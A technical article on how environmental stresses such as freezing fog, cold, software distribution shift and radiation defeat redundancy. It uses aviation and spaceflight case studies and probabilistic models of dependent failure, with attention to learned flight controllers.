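# Common-mode failures in learned control systems under environmental stress

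## Redundancy, shared failures and learned controllers

Redundancy means giving a system more than one part that can do the same job, so that the system keeps working when one part fails. Engineers build it into aircraft, nuclear plants and spacecraft, where no single part is reliable enough. It works as long as the parts do not fail together. Much of the literature uses "common-mode failure" loosely to mean that one cause, such as cold, ice, radiation or a power cut, disables several parts at once. Engineers developed most of their methods against such failures for hardware and hand-written software. Some control systems now also contain a model that has learned its behaviour from data, and it is an open question how far those methods apply to them.

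### A drone in freezing fog

A drone carrying blood samples between two hospitals on a winter morning might have rotors for vertical take-off and wings for cruising. Chhetri, Jetawatthana and Khamvilai (2026) consider this hybrid layout ideal for remote and hard-to-reach places in *A Survey of Medical Drones from Flight Dynamics, Guidance, Navigation, and Control*.

Its autopilot repeats one cycle many times a second. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure rotation and acceleration, a satellite receiver gives position, a barometer gives height and a camera views the ground. A pitot tube, a small forward-facing pipe, measures the pressure of the oncoming air, which gives the airspeed. An estimator combines these imperfect readings into one best estimate of position, speed and tilt. The estimator is usually a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weights each measurement according to its expected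 error and combines it with a prediction from the moment before.

The controller compares the estimate with the planned flight and computes a correction. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, the correction passes through position control, attitude control, rate control, a mixer that divides the demand among the motors, and the motor drivers, according to Grob and Bresciani's slides for PX4 developers. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows the same cascade for multirotors, with the estimator feeding the control loops. The motors draw current from the battery, the aircraft moves, the sensors measure the new motion, and the cycle starts again.

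Freezing fog consists of droplets that are still liquid below 0 °C and freeze where they strike the aircraft. As Hann (2022) points out in *Hazards of In-flight Icing on Unmanned Aircraft*, there is no pilot on board to see this happen. The harm depends heavily on droplet size. In *UAV Icing*, Müller, Villeneuve and Hann (2026) tested a half-metre propeller, sized for a 25 kg winged drone, in an icing wind tunnel. After one minute, it had lost 25% of its thrust with 20-micrometre droplets and all of it with 40-micrometre droplets. Flights through natural supercooled cloud have encountered average droplet sizes of only 9 to 13 micrometres, so the 25% loss is probably the better guide to fog.

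*Full-Vehicle Experimental Investigation of Propeller Icing on a Hovering Quadcopter* (Ercan and Dalkın, 2025) tested the whole control loop on an unmodified consumer quadcopter. The aircraft hovered one metre above the floor of a cold chamber, in a 5 m/s crosswind laden with supercooled spray. At −5 °C, ice grew on the blades and broke off unevenly, the flight controller made continual corrections, and the motors drew more current. Over about seven minutes, the voltage at the front-left motor fell from 12.29 to 11.48 volts and the remaining battery charge fell from 3,158 to 2,206 milliampere-hours. The study compared two kinds of ice but did not include flight in clear air, so part of that drain came from hovering itself. Control became difficult after about 230 seconds and very difficult after 360. For nearly four minutes, then, the feedback loop compensated for the ice, and the aircraft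 flew more or less normally while its power reserves shrank. *UAV Icing* (Müller and Hann, 2024) reports that a drone may lose height and stability once its rotors need more power than the powertrain can deliver.

The pitot tube may fail even sooner. UBIQ Aerospace, which sells ice protection for drones and with which Hann and Müller are also affiliated, ranks the airspeed sensor as the part most sensitive to ice and says it can block within seconds. PX4's *Airspeed Validation* describes a fixed-wing flight in which this sensor iced up. One software check tests whether measured airspeed rises, as it should, when the nose is down and the throttle is above its normal setting. It did not rise, and after four seconds the check rejected the sensor. A second check compares the probe's reading with the airspeed implied by satellite navigation and the wind estimate. It would have taken more than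 a minute longer to reject the sensor, because the software had meanwhile adjusted its correction factor for the probe, which hid part of the error.

### Where a trained model enters the loop

Engineers wrote every rule in the loop described so far, down to the thresholds of the airspeed checks. In a learned controller, a model trained on data or by trial and error chooses actions or interprets the scene. The model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Training sets the weights of the connections between these units.

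The network can perform different parts of the control loop. In perception, it turns a camera image into a map of obstacles or the location of a landing pad. In state estimation, it can replace the Kalman filter or give it an extra measurement, such as speed estimated from successive images. To choose actions, it converts the state estimate into motor commands or targets for the inner control loops. An end-to-end controller uses one network for all of these steps, from images to flight commands.

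Perception networks mostly learn from examples. People label a large set of images, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its outputs come close to the labels. Networks that choose actions more often learn by reinforcement learning. The network flies a simulated drone, a formula called the reward scores each flight, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards behaviour that scores higher. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) applies this method to a very small research quadcopter. Its controller has four hidden layers of 32 units each, and its input includes past estimates and past actions. A conventional alternative is a PID controller, which computes each correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The network has 3,072 weights between its hidden layers alone, and no single one has a meaning of its own, whereas an engineer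 can read a PID loop's three gains and say what each one does.

Training takes more computation when the controller uses cameras. *E2E-Fly* (2026) uses a simulator that renders up to 6,000 depth images a second and a curriculum that orders the practice by difficulty. The trained network then flies a real drone without further training. *Vision-Based End-to-End Learning for UAV Traversal of Irregular Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) compresses each image to 192 numbers and passes them through a network with a memory of earlier moments. In a differentiable simulation, the training algorithm can use the simulator's equations to calculate how a small change in any of the network's weights would alter the flight, instead of finding out by trial and error as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

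Learned flight controllers are not yet routine equipment. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) notes that the networks have to stay small because flight computers have little memory and processing power. PX4's *Neural Network Control* lists two options, both marked as experimental. One is meant to fly different quadcopters without retraining. The other comes with a network for a single airframe, and PX4's *Neural Networks* recommends that owners of other aircraft train their own. A change of airframe is a mild departure from the training conditions, and freezing fog may be a larger one if the training simulation did not include it.

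### Channels, votes and very small numbers

Engineers usually guard against the failure of a part by adding a second one. Airliners carry several pitot tubes for this reason. When one gives wrong values, the pilot manually selects a good source. Airbus' *Airspeed information whatever the conditions* (2025) describes a function that finds and drops the faulty sensor automatically. Drones can also carry several airspeed sensors, though PX4 still labels this setup experimental.

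Engineers also duplicate whole channels, each of which is a complete path from sensing to command. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes the Boeing 777 as having three channels with identical flight computers, each containing three computing lanes built on different processors. The use of different processors is an example of diversity, which is redundancy between parts that differ in design, physical principle, data or training.

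Suppose that the delivery drone has two channels, that each fails once in 1,000 demands (a demand being an occasion on which it has to work), and that either one can fly the aircraft alone. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

A third independent channel with the same failure rate would reduce the probability of all the channels failing together to one in a billion. Each added channel multiplies that probability by a thousandth, so a few mediocre parts make, on paper, a very reliable system. The calculation also gives failure probabilities that engineers could never confirm by testing. At one demand a minute, a million demands take almost two years. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the requirement for the 777's flight computers is a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, or one failure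 in more than a million years of continuous flight.

The one-in-a-million figure for two channels contains a hidden condition: the failed channel has to stop, or something has to identify it. If two airspeed readings are 25 m/s and 3 m/s, their disagreement reveals a fault but not its location. With three channels a vote can settle the matter. In 2-out-of-3 voting the system follows any two channels that agree, and a common variant takes the middle value, so that readings of 25, 25 and 3 give 25. Such a system fails when at least two of its three channels fail. There are three possible pairs, and with p for the failure probability of one channel the exact expression is

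3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 1/1,000, the voted trio's failure probability is about 3 in a million, three times that of the ideal pair. Designers accept this because the trio can outvote a channel that gives wrong output with no sign of a fault.

All of these results depend on the channels failing independently, which means that the chance of both failing equals the product of their separate chances. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, but the second fails half the time when the first has failed, the pair fails once in 2,000 demands, 500 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

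### Three ways to fail together

Ice can easily produce a number like 1/2 on the drone. Suppose the aircraft has three airspeed probes, two of the same model mounted side by side on the nose and a third of another kind elsewhere on the airframe. The fog blocks the two identical probes within moments of each other, and both read 3 m/s at a true speed of 25 m/s. The vote follows the majority and rejects the only correct reading. In the drone forum thread *AHRS_WIND_MAX and ARSPD_WIND_MAX*, one contributor writes that with triple sensors a single failure is easy to handle, while a double failure is harder to sense.

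This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more parts fail because of a shared cause. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists temperature, vibration, contaminants and poor maintenance among the typical causes. The failure is also a common-mode failure in the strict sense, because the two probes fail in the same way. This similarity defeats the vote, since two channels that fail differently will seldom agree.

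Cold can meanwhile slow the chemical reactions in the battery, which reduces the power it can deliver, and cover the camera's lens with frost. These failures have a common cause but not a common mode, since the battery delivers too little power while the camera produces a useless image. A voter would not help, because the two parts do different jobs. Both are necessary to the flight, though, and a plan that relies on the camera when the airspeed reading fails, or on a strong battery when the propellers ice up, loses its backup when it is needed.

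If the motors draw so much current from the cold battery that the supply voltage drops below what the flight computer requires, the computer resets. This is a cascading failure, in which the failure of one part causes another to fail. The reset is hypothetical. In Ercan and Dalkın's chamber the voltage fell by about 0.8 volts, and a loss of stability followed. The SAE paper *Redundancy Killers* also distinguishes between a failure that spreads from one element to the next and an outside event that strikes both. The difference matters for design because a separate power supply for the computer prevents the battery's voltage drop from resetting it but does nothing about the fog. If the second supply is another cold battery, the cold is again a shared cause of failure.

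One environmental condition can take out sensors, power and software together. Strictly, this is a common-cause failure, because a blocked probe, a weak battery and a program in error fail in different ways, but many authors call it common-mode. *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* (Watson and Edwards, 1979) used that phrase for the whole class, and a NASA conference paper by Jones (2012) has "common mode" in its abstract and "common cause" among its keywords. A reader's comment under Accendo Reliability's *Common Mode Failures* cites the machine-safety standard ISO 12100, which distinguishes the two terms and reserves "common cause" for failures that are not consequences of each other.

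Two identical pumps will normally break on different days, but two identical programs that receive the same inputs give the same results. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that such copies offer no protection against a software fault. Likewise, if a trained network misreads a frosted image, a copy of it on a second flight computer will misread that image too.

Jones (2025) states in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that no amount of redundancy can bring a system's failure probability below that of the common cause. If fog disables every channel once in 10,000 demands, a drone fails at least that often whether it has two channels or ten.

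Freezing fog is an example of a stress state, a condition of the environment that changes the failure probability of several parts together. Variation in the weather alone is enough to make the parts' failures dependent, even when no wire or pipe connects them. The product 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 used failure probabilities averaged over all conditions, from fog to clear sky. How much of that calculation remains valid when a single stress state affects every part at once, and when one of the parts is a trained model?

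## How one environmental stress disables sensors, power and software together

An environmental stress such as freezing fog, a cold night or a solar storm can make redundant parts fail together in three ways. The simplest is direct damage, as when the same ice blocks two probes. The stress can also weaken a shared resource, such as power, heat or a communication link, and so disable parts it never touched, as when robotaxis stalled during a blackout in San Francisco. Finally, the stress can expose a shared design fault by producing an input that the programmers did not allow for, so that every copy of the software fails while the hardware still works.

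A defence that blocks one route to failure can leave the others open. A heater keeps ice off a probe but drains the battery that other components share. Separate power supplies for each flight computer do not protect them from an error in the code they share.

None of the aircraft and spacecraft below had a learned controller. They are useful because, in all but one case, investigators or operators have finished reconstructing what went wrong, once down to a single software variable. The exception is an October 2025 Airbus incident, whose official investigation was still open in August 2026.

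### Two frozen vanes and a correct third

A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Small vanes on an airliner's fuselage measure this angle, called the angle of attack, by turning with the airflow. The Airbus A320 has three vanes, and its flight computers use their readings to stop a pilot from pulling the nose up into a stall. Airbus calls this function high angle-of-attack protection.

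On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan while its crew was demonstrating this protection, killing all seven people on board. The airline had leased the A320 and was about to return it to its owner, Air New Zealand. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011) of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, trace the accident to the washing of the aircraft.

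Three days before the flight, after a repaint, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage with cold water. They did not follow the prescribed procedure and left the angle-of-attack sensors uncovered. Water entered the casings of two sensors, one on each side of the fuselage. It froze during the cruise, and both vanes stopped at the same angle. *XL AIRWAYS Germany* (2008) reports that this happened in level flight at about 32,000 feet and that the vanes did not move again before the crash. The investigation later showed that a high-pressure jet can push a small amount of water into such a sensor, enough to block it once frozen.

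After about an hour, the aircraft returned towards Perpignan. At about 4,000 feet, the crew improvised the check by reducing thrust, letting the speed fall and waiting for the protection to activate. It did not, because the two blocked vanes had disabled it and had also made the displayed activation speeds wrong. The stall warning then sounded, close to the wing's theoretical stall angle. The captain added thrust and lowered the nose, as pilots learn to do.

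Shortly afterwards the flight controls changed to a simpler mode without automatic trim. During the slowdown the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position, and the captain did not reset it by hand. As thrust and speed increased, he could not hold the nose down. It rose past 50 degrees, and the aircraft climbed about 1,000 feet before falling into the sea.

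Here the stress damaged the sensors directly, and the redundancy was meant to cover the failure of one vane. Pen Test Partners' *Airbus AoA angle of attack sensor issue* describes how the closely related A321 uses a vote among its three sensors to discount a faulty one. Two vanes stuck at the same angle outvote a correct third, as in the example of the drone's iced probes. The stall warning, which used the third vane's measurement, shows that this vane still worked. The aircraft therefore had a correct measurement when it needed one, but the protection did not use it.

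Every airliner cruises in air cold enough to freeze water, but these vanes failed together because one maintenance job had wetted two of them. Covering the sensors during the rinse would have taken little effort and prevented the accident. A software check might also have prevented it, since a vane that holds exactly the same angle while the aircraft slows down is almost certainly stuck. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the crew did not know about the blocked sensors and performed the low-speed checks at a relatively low altitude. More height would have given them a better chance of recovery.

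Similar blockages occurred in 2014, when two frozen vanes on an A321 made the protection push the nose down although there was no danger of a stall. That aircraft landed safely. EASA's *Navigation* (2018), a directive from the European aviation safety regulator, orders the replacement of angle-of-attack sensors across the A320 family. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2018), from the American regulator, reports that upgraded flight-computer software on the larger A330 had not detected some blocked vanes, and requires a further upgrade.

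Ice also blocked the pitot probes of Air France flight 447, an A330 crossing the Atlantic on the night of 1 June 2009, and the aircraft lost its airspeed readings. It carried three probes so that losing one would not matter, but all three flew through the same cloud of ice crystals. The computers detected a fault because the readings disagreed, unlike the false readings they had accepted at Perpignan. The autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. They pulled the nose up into a stall and never recovered, although the probes were working again within about a minute. All 228 people on board died.

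Probes that tolerate ice crystals would have stopped this chain of failures at its start, and a speed estimate that does not depend on outside air pressure might have done the same. Detection alone was not enough, because the crew, who were the fallback, lost control. EASA later addressed a related danger on the A330 and A340, where the autopilot could become available again while the airspeed was still unreliable and then command an abrupt change of pitch. New flight computer software now prevents the autopilot from engaging in these conditions.

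### A helicopter in the Martian winter

Ingenuity, a small solar-powered helicopter, landed on Mars with NASA's Perseverance rover in 2021. Engineers designed it for a short test campaign in the Martian spring, but it was still in service when winter came to Jezero Crater in 2022.

A dust storm in January 2022 had already directly damaged several systems on NASA's Ingenuity Mars helicopter. In the first self-test afterwards, NASA found that all six of the small motors that set the pitch of the rotor blades were meeting unusual resistance because dust and sand had got into the mechanism. Having several motors does not protect against dust that reaches all of them. The team also had to update a mask that marks which regions of the camera image the navigation software should ignore.

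The winter affected Ingenuity's systems through their shared energy supply. NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction*, a post by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, describes how dust in the air, shorter days and lower temperatures reduced the energy budget until Ingenuity could no longer keep itself warm overnight. The team let it shut down each evening, so its interior cooled to about −80 °C and its electronics reset. Many components were not built for such cold, and the daily temperature swing stressed them further.

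While preparing the helicopter to fly again, the team found that its inclinometer had stopped working. This sensor uses two accelerometers to measure the direction of gravity before take-off. The navigation software needs that measurement to work out the helicopter's initial tilt, and it cannot function properly in flight without it. The cold probably caused the failure, but nobody could inspect the sensor to confirm this. If so, the helicopter had too little energy to keep the sensor warm, the cold disabled the sensor, and the software lost the information it needed to start.

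During flight, Ingenuity used a camera, a laser rangefinder and an inertial measurement unit, which contains accelerometers. Those accelerometers could also sense gravity on the ground, though somewhat less accurately than the inclinometer. The team wrote a software patch that intercepted the inclinometer's useless data and replaced it with packets built from the inertial unit's measurements, so the navigation algorithms did not have to change. The engineers had prepared the patch before the landing on Mars and kept it in reserve, so they could start sending it within days of finding the fault.

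The helicopter survived the winter, according to The Space Bucket's *How NASA's Mars Helicopter Survived A Martian Winter*, and made its last flight in January 2024. This was partly luck. The two sets of accelerometers worked on the same physical principle and went through the same cold nights, so having two protected against any failure except one that destroyed both. The team also discovered the fault while the helicopter was on the ground and could spend several Martian days on the repair, whereas a delivery drone that loses its attitude reading in fog has seconds to respond. The repair depended on a radio link through Perseverance, and the next planned flight was meant to keep the helicopter within the rover's range.

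Enough stored energy to run the heaters all night, or electronics rated for −80 °C, would have guarded against the failure earlier in the chain, but Ingenuity needed neither for a few flights in spring.

Airliners can have the same kind of weakness in their power supply. The A330 and A340 have three primary flight control computers, and EASA reports that computers 2 and 3 took their power from the same bus bar, a conductor that feeds many devices. An engine failure can disturb the voltage on that bar and make a computer reset. In simulator trials with computer 1 already out of service, a reset of the other two during the take-off rotation caused a brief loss of elevator control in the worst case. Having three computers protected against the failure of any one of them, but not against a disturbance in a supply that two shared. A second supply to computer 3, from a different bus bar, prevents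 its reset. The trigger in these trials was an engine failure, but a disturbance from any other source would also reach both computers through the shared bar.

### Two healthy units and one overflow

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, lasted about 40 seconds. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) established the cause with unusual certainty because searchers recovered both failed units near the launch pad and engineers read the error details from the units' memory.

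These units were inertial reference systems. Each used gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer to measure the rocket's motion and orientation, and sent the results to the rocket's main computer. Ariane 5 carried two, with identical hardware and software. Both ran at the same time, and the main computer would switch to the backup if the active one failed.

The software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the unit with gravity and north while the rocket stood on the pad. This function had no use after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, the extra running time had let the launch team halt a countdown in its last seconds and resume without realigning the unit, which takes 45 minutes or more. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept the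 code so that the two rockets would share software.

In flight, the alignment code kept computing a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converting it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the value in the standby unit passed the limit, the conversion failed, and the unit's computer shut down. The active unit did the same roughly 0.05 seconds later.

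As the active unit failed, it sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and aerodynamic forces began to tear it apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

Both units shut down because they ran code with the same design fault. The second unit was a backup in case the first unit's electronics broke down, and the rule that a unit should shut down on any error was based on the same thinking. The board attributed the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Switching to an identical unit is sensible after a component burns out, but here the rule shut down two units that the board judged to be still healthy.

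The programmers knew that conversions of this kind could fail, and they protected four of the seven variables they had identified as at risk. They left the other three unprotected because the computer was to use no more than 80% of its capacity, and because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

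The stress in the Ariane 5 accident was the rocket's trajectory, not the weather. The trajectory did not damage the hardware, but it took the software outside the range it was designed for. In machine learning, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use is called distribution shift, and Ariane 5 is an example from hand-written code.

The chain of failures would have stopped if the programmers had protected the conversion or switched the alignment off at lift-off. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* states the general rule that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". The chain would also have stopped if the unit had kept sending its best estimate after the error.

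A test would also have caught the fault. The supplier had tested the units under harsher environmental conditions than the flight required, but nobody had tested how they responded to the accelerations of an Ariane 5 launch. The project had planned to connect the real units to its simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. The engineers had technically valid reasons, among them that the test signals could not match the precision of the real sensors, but the board concluded that simulated accelerometer signals and a turntable would have been enough to expose the failure.

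Ashmore and colleagues describe a type of military aircraft that had been thoroughly tested, with dozens in front-line service. During a weapons test, extra recording equipment showed that passing Mach 1, the speed of sound, made all the onboard computers fail and restart. The aircraft had enough momentum and mechanical control to keep flying while the computers restarted, and the pilot did not notice.

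### Three flight computers lost at touchdown

On 14 June 2020, China Airlines flight CI202 landed at Taipei's Songshan airport in rain, on a wet runway and with a tailwind. Within about four seconds of touchdown, the A330 lost all three of its primary flight control computers. The wing spoilers, which press the aircraft onto its wheels, retracted, and the thrust reversers and automatic brakes did not work. The pilots pressed the brake pedals as hard as they could, and the aircraft stopped 30 feet before the end of the runway, compared with a calculated margin of 172 feet. According to Aviation Safety Network, none of the 87 people on board was hurt.

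AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* reproduces the Taiwanese investigators' findings. Each flight control computer has two halves, one that commands and one that monitors. Both calculate the rudder command, and the computer stops if their results differ by more than a set threshold. The halves are not perfectly synchronized, so they can read a changing input at slightly different moments. At touchdown, the pilot was moving the rudder pedals while the software was switching to its control rules for the ground. Computer 1's halves were far enough out of sync that this movement pushed the difference between their results past the threshold. Computers 2 and 3 took over in turn, but their halves were also badly out of sync, and both stopped for the same reason. Technicians later examined computer 1 and found no fault.

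This was another shared design fault, and it was in the monitoring. The comparison between the halves is meant to detect when a computer has started to give wrong output, so that the other two can take over. Here a false alarm disabled all three, as an unnecessary shutdown had disabled both units on Ariane 5.

The same design had completed 8.7 million flights without a triple failure at touchdown. Even over that many flights, three independent failures on one landing would be a very unlikely coincidence. If the failures were independent and equally probable, each computer would have to fail on about one landing in 206 to produce one triple failure in 8.7 million landings (206³ ≈ 8.7 million), and airlines would very likely have noticed a fault that common.

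Daniels (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, identifies the incident as a case of the Byzantine Generals problem, which is how members of a group can agree when they may receive conflicting information. Leslie Lamport published a solution in 1982. In the A330, the two halves of each computer received different values for what should have been the same input. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, presents the incident as a problem that computer science had already solved. If the two halves had first agreed on a single set of input values, the movement of the pedals could not have made their results diverge. Synchronizing the halves more closely would have had a similar effect. EASA (2025) gives the same root cause as the Taiwanese report and requires newer software in the flight control computers.

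A braking path that did not need the three computers saved the aircraft. The thrust reversers needed an unlocking signal from computer 1 or 3, the spoilers needed at least one working computer, and the automatic brakes needed two. These seemingly separate ways to stop all depended on the same set of computers. Losing any of them was more serious because rain had made the runway wet.

### Solar radiation and the A320

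On 30 October 2025, an A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a pilot command while cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* states that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial index of the US National Transportation Safety Board's records.

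Airbus traced a possible cause to the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which controls the aircraft's pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes an alert in which Airbus told airlines that one type of ELAC is vulnerable to solar flares when it runs software version L104. On 28 November, European and American regulators ordered airlines to act. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) describes the worst case as a loss of control, after which the aircraft breaks up in the air.

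Most aircraft only had to go back to the previous software version. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that about 1,000 older jets were expected to need new hardware. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* later reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed modification.

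The suspected mechanism is a single event upset, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips a stored bit. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners normally tolerate this mainly through redundancy, because radiation-resistant chips are heavier and slower. A particle corrupts only one channel, and the others outvote it. He guesses that version L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and the software did not protect well enough, but Airbus has not published the details.

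Fortune reports a malfunction in one computer, ELAC 2, and the BEA says the pitch-down probably occurred during a switch from one ELAC to another. This evidence does not show that redundant computers failed together on this flight. If Daniels is right, a random error in one channel got through because a software update had moved part of the system outside the protection of the others. But every computer running L104, on about 6,000 aircraft, had the same weakness, and a strong solar storm would increase the rate of particle strikes on many of them at once. The case therefore belongs with the shared design faults, though so far only as a vulnerability, not a demonstrated joint failure.

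The official findings are also provisional. The NTSB describes the ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor. Its investigators have attended an examination of the computers at Thales, which made them, and have sent other components to their manufacturers for data recovery and testing. Asianet Newsable reports that experts disagree about whether the sun was responsible.

Daniels describes a defence that could have contained such an error, from his work on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380. The system already had several redundant channels, but EASA also required protection inside the software. The team kept three copies of every critical value and stored one of them with its zeros and ones swapped. If a particle changed one copy, the software could detect the difference and restore the value from another. The swapped copy also guards against a fault that affects all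 three copies at once. If a fault overwrote them all with zeros, the swapped copy would represent a different number from the other two.

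## Why varying conditions make failures dependent

The failures described so far had links that investigators could trace, such as a shared bus bar. Even without such a link, redundant parts that work in the same changing conditions fail together more often than one would expect from multiplying their individual failure probabilities. Researchers explained why in the 1980s, separately for hardware and for software, and the core of the result can be written in one line of algebra.

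### Two channels in bad weather

Suppose the delivery drone has two channels, either of which can fly it alone. Severe weather accounts for 1% of demands. Each channel fails with probability 0.2 in severe weather and 0.001 otherwise. Within each kind of weather, the two channels fail independently.

Averaged over all weather, each channel fails with probability

0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00299,

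or 0.299% of the time. An engineer who knew only this average and assumed independence would square it and expect about 9 joint failures per million demands. The correct calculation squares the probabilities within each kind of weather and averages afterwards:

0.01 × 0.2² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000401.

That is about 401 joint failures per million demands, 45 times as many.

The gap arises because one channel's failure is evidence of severe weather. The chance that the weather is severe is 1% before either channel fails and 67% once one has failed. The chance that the other channel fails on the same demand therefore rises from 0.3% to 13.4%, although neither channel has affected the other.

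About 400 of the 401 joint failures per million demands fall in the 1% of demands with severe weather, so the value of an improvement depends mostly on how much it helps in those conditions. Making both channels perfect in fair weather would cut each channel's failure rate by a third, but would only reduce joint failures from 401 to 400 per million. Halving each channel's failure probability in severe weather would reduce joint failures to about 101 per million. Adding a third channel of the same kind would reduce the rate at which all channels fail together to 80 per million, a fivefold improvement. If the channels failed independently, the improvement would be more than 300-fold.

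### The mean of the squares

The same reasoning works for any number of conditions. Let x stand for a condition and θ(x) for the probability that a channel fails in it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call θ the difficulty function. If two channels fail independently within condition x, both fail with probability θ(x)². The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of this quantity over all conditions, weighted by how often each one occurs:

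P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E is the weighted average, and Var(θ) is the variance, the average squared distance of θ from its mean. An engineer who assumes independence gets (E[θ])², which is too low by Var(θ). For the drone, (E[θ])² is about 9 per million and Var(θ) is about 392 per million.

The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value in every condition that can occur. Two channels with the same difficulty function are therefore independent overall only if their failure probability never changes with the conditions. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, prove this for any number of channels and illustrate it with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands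 tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not the 0.25 that independence would give.

A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that channels fail independently. Channels that fail on only one demand in a million are completely dependent if they always fail on the same one. Channels can also fail often and still be independent, as when each fails on 10% of demands whatever the weather.

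Dividing the joint probability by E[θ] gives the chance that the second channel fails once the first has failed:

P(second fails | first has failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

For the drone, this is 0.003 + 0.131 = 0.134, the 13.4% found above. Engineers who cannot calculate this dependence often assume a single number for it, the beta factor.

### Stressful environments and difficult inputs

R. P. Hughes published the hardware form of this model in 1987. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains it with an emergency cooling system that has two similar pumps and works if either starts. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on all pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

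Hughes (1988), in *A Framework for Dependent Failure Analysis*, uses the word "environment" very broadly, to include the quality of maintenance and manufacture as well as temperature. By this definition, the A320 that crashed near Perpignan was in a different environment from other A320s in equally cold air, because workers had rinsed its angle-of-attack sensors without covering them.

Variation between environments can make a pair of pumps fail more often, even if each pump's average failure probability stays the same. If a pump fails with probability 0.1 in every environment, a pair fails with probability 0.01. If one environment in ten makes every pump fail and the other nine make none fail, the pair fails with probability 0.1, as often as a single pump, so the second pump adds no protection. Littlewood expects real equipment to fall between these extremes.

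Eckhardt and Lee model programs that separate teams write to the same specification. In their model, x is one input to the program, such as a set of sensor readings, and the environment is the probability of each input occurring in use. A single input in their model therefore corresponds to a whole environment in Hughes's. Littlewood's example of a difficult input comes from an aircraft landing in severe wind shear, where the correct response is harder to program than it is for level flight in perfect conditions.

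The two models also differ in what is random. A pump may fail today and start tomorrow under the same conditions, but in this model a program that fails on an input fails on it every time. The randomness lies in the choice of program, so θ(x) is the probability of failure on x for a program picked at random from all those that teams might have written.

Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. A team asked to write the software produces program P with probability 0.1, Q with 0.2, R with 0.4 and S with 0.3.

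| Input | How often it occurs | Programs that fail on it | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | P | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | Q, R | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | P, Q, R | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | S | 0.3 |

For each input, θ is the sum of the probabilities of the programs that fail on it, so for input 3 it is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. A single randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands. If two teams each write a program without any contact, both programs fail on 0.37% of demands on average. If their failures were independent, this figure would be 0.0034%, about 110 times lower. The second program therefore prevents only about a third of the first one's failures.

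Littlewood and colleagues recall that before Eckhardt and Lee's model, people who built systems from separately developed programs used "independent" loosely, both for teams that did not communicate and for programs whose failures were statistically unrelated. The model separates the two meanings. Even if teams work completely separately, their programs' failures are independent only for a known input, and nobody knows in advance which input will come next.

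### Seventeen versions instead of five

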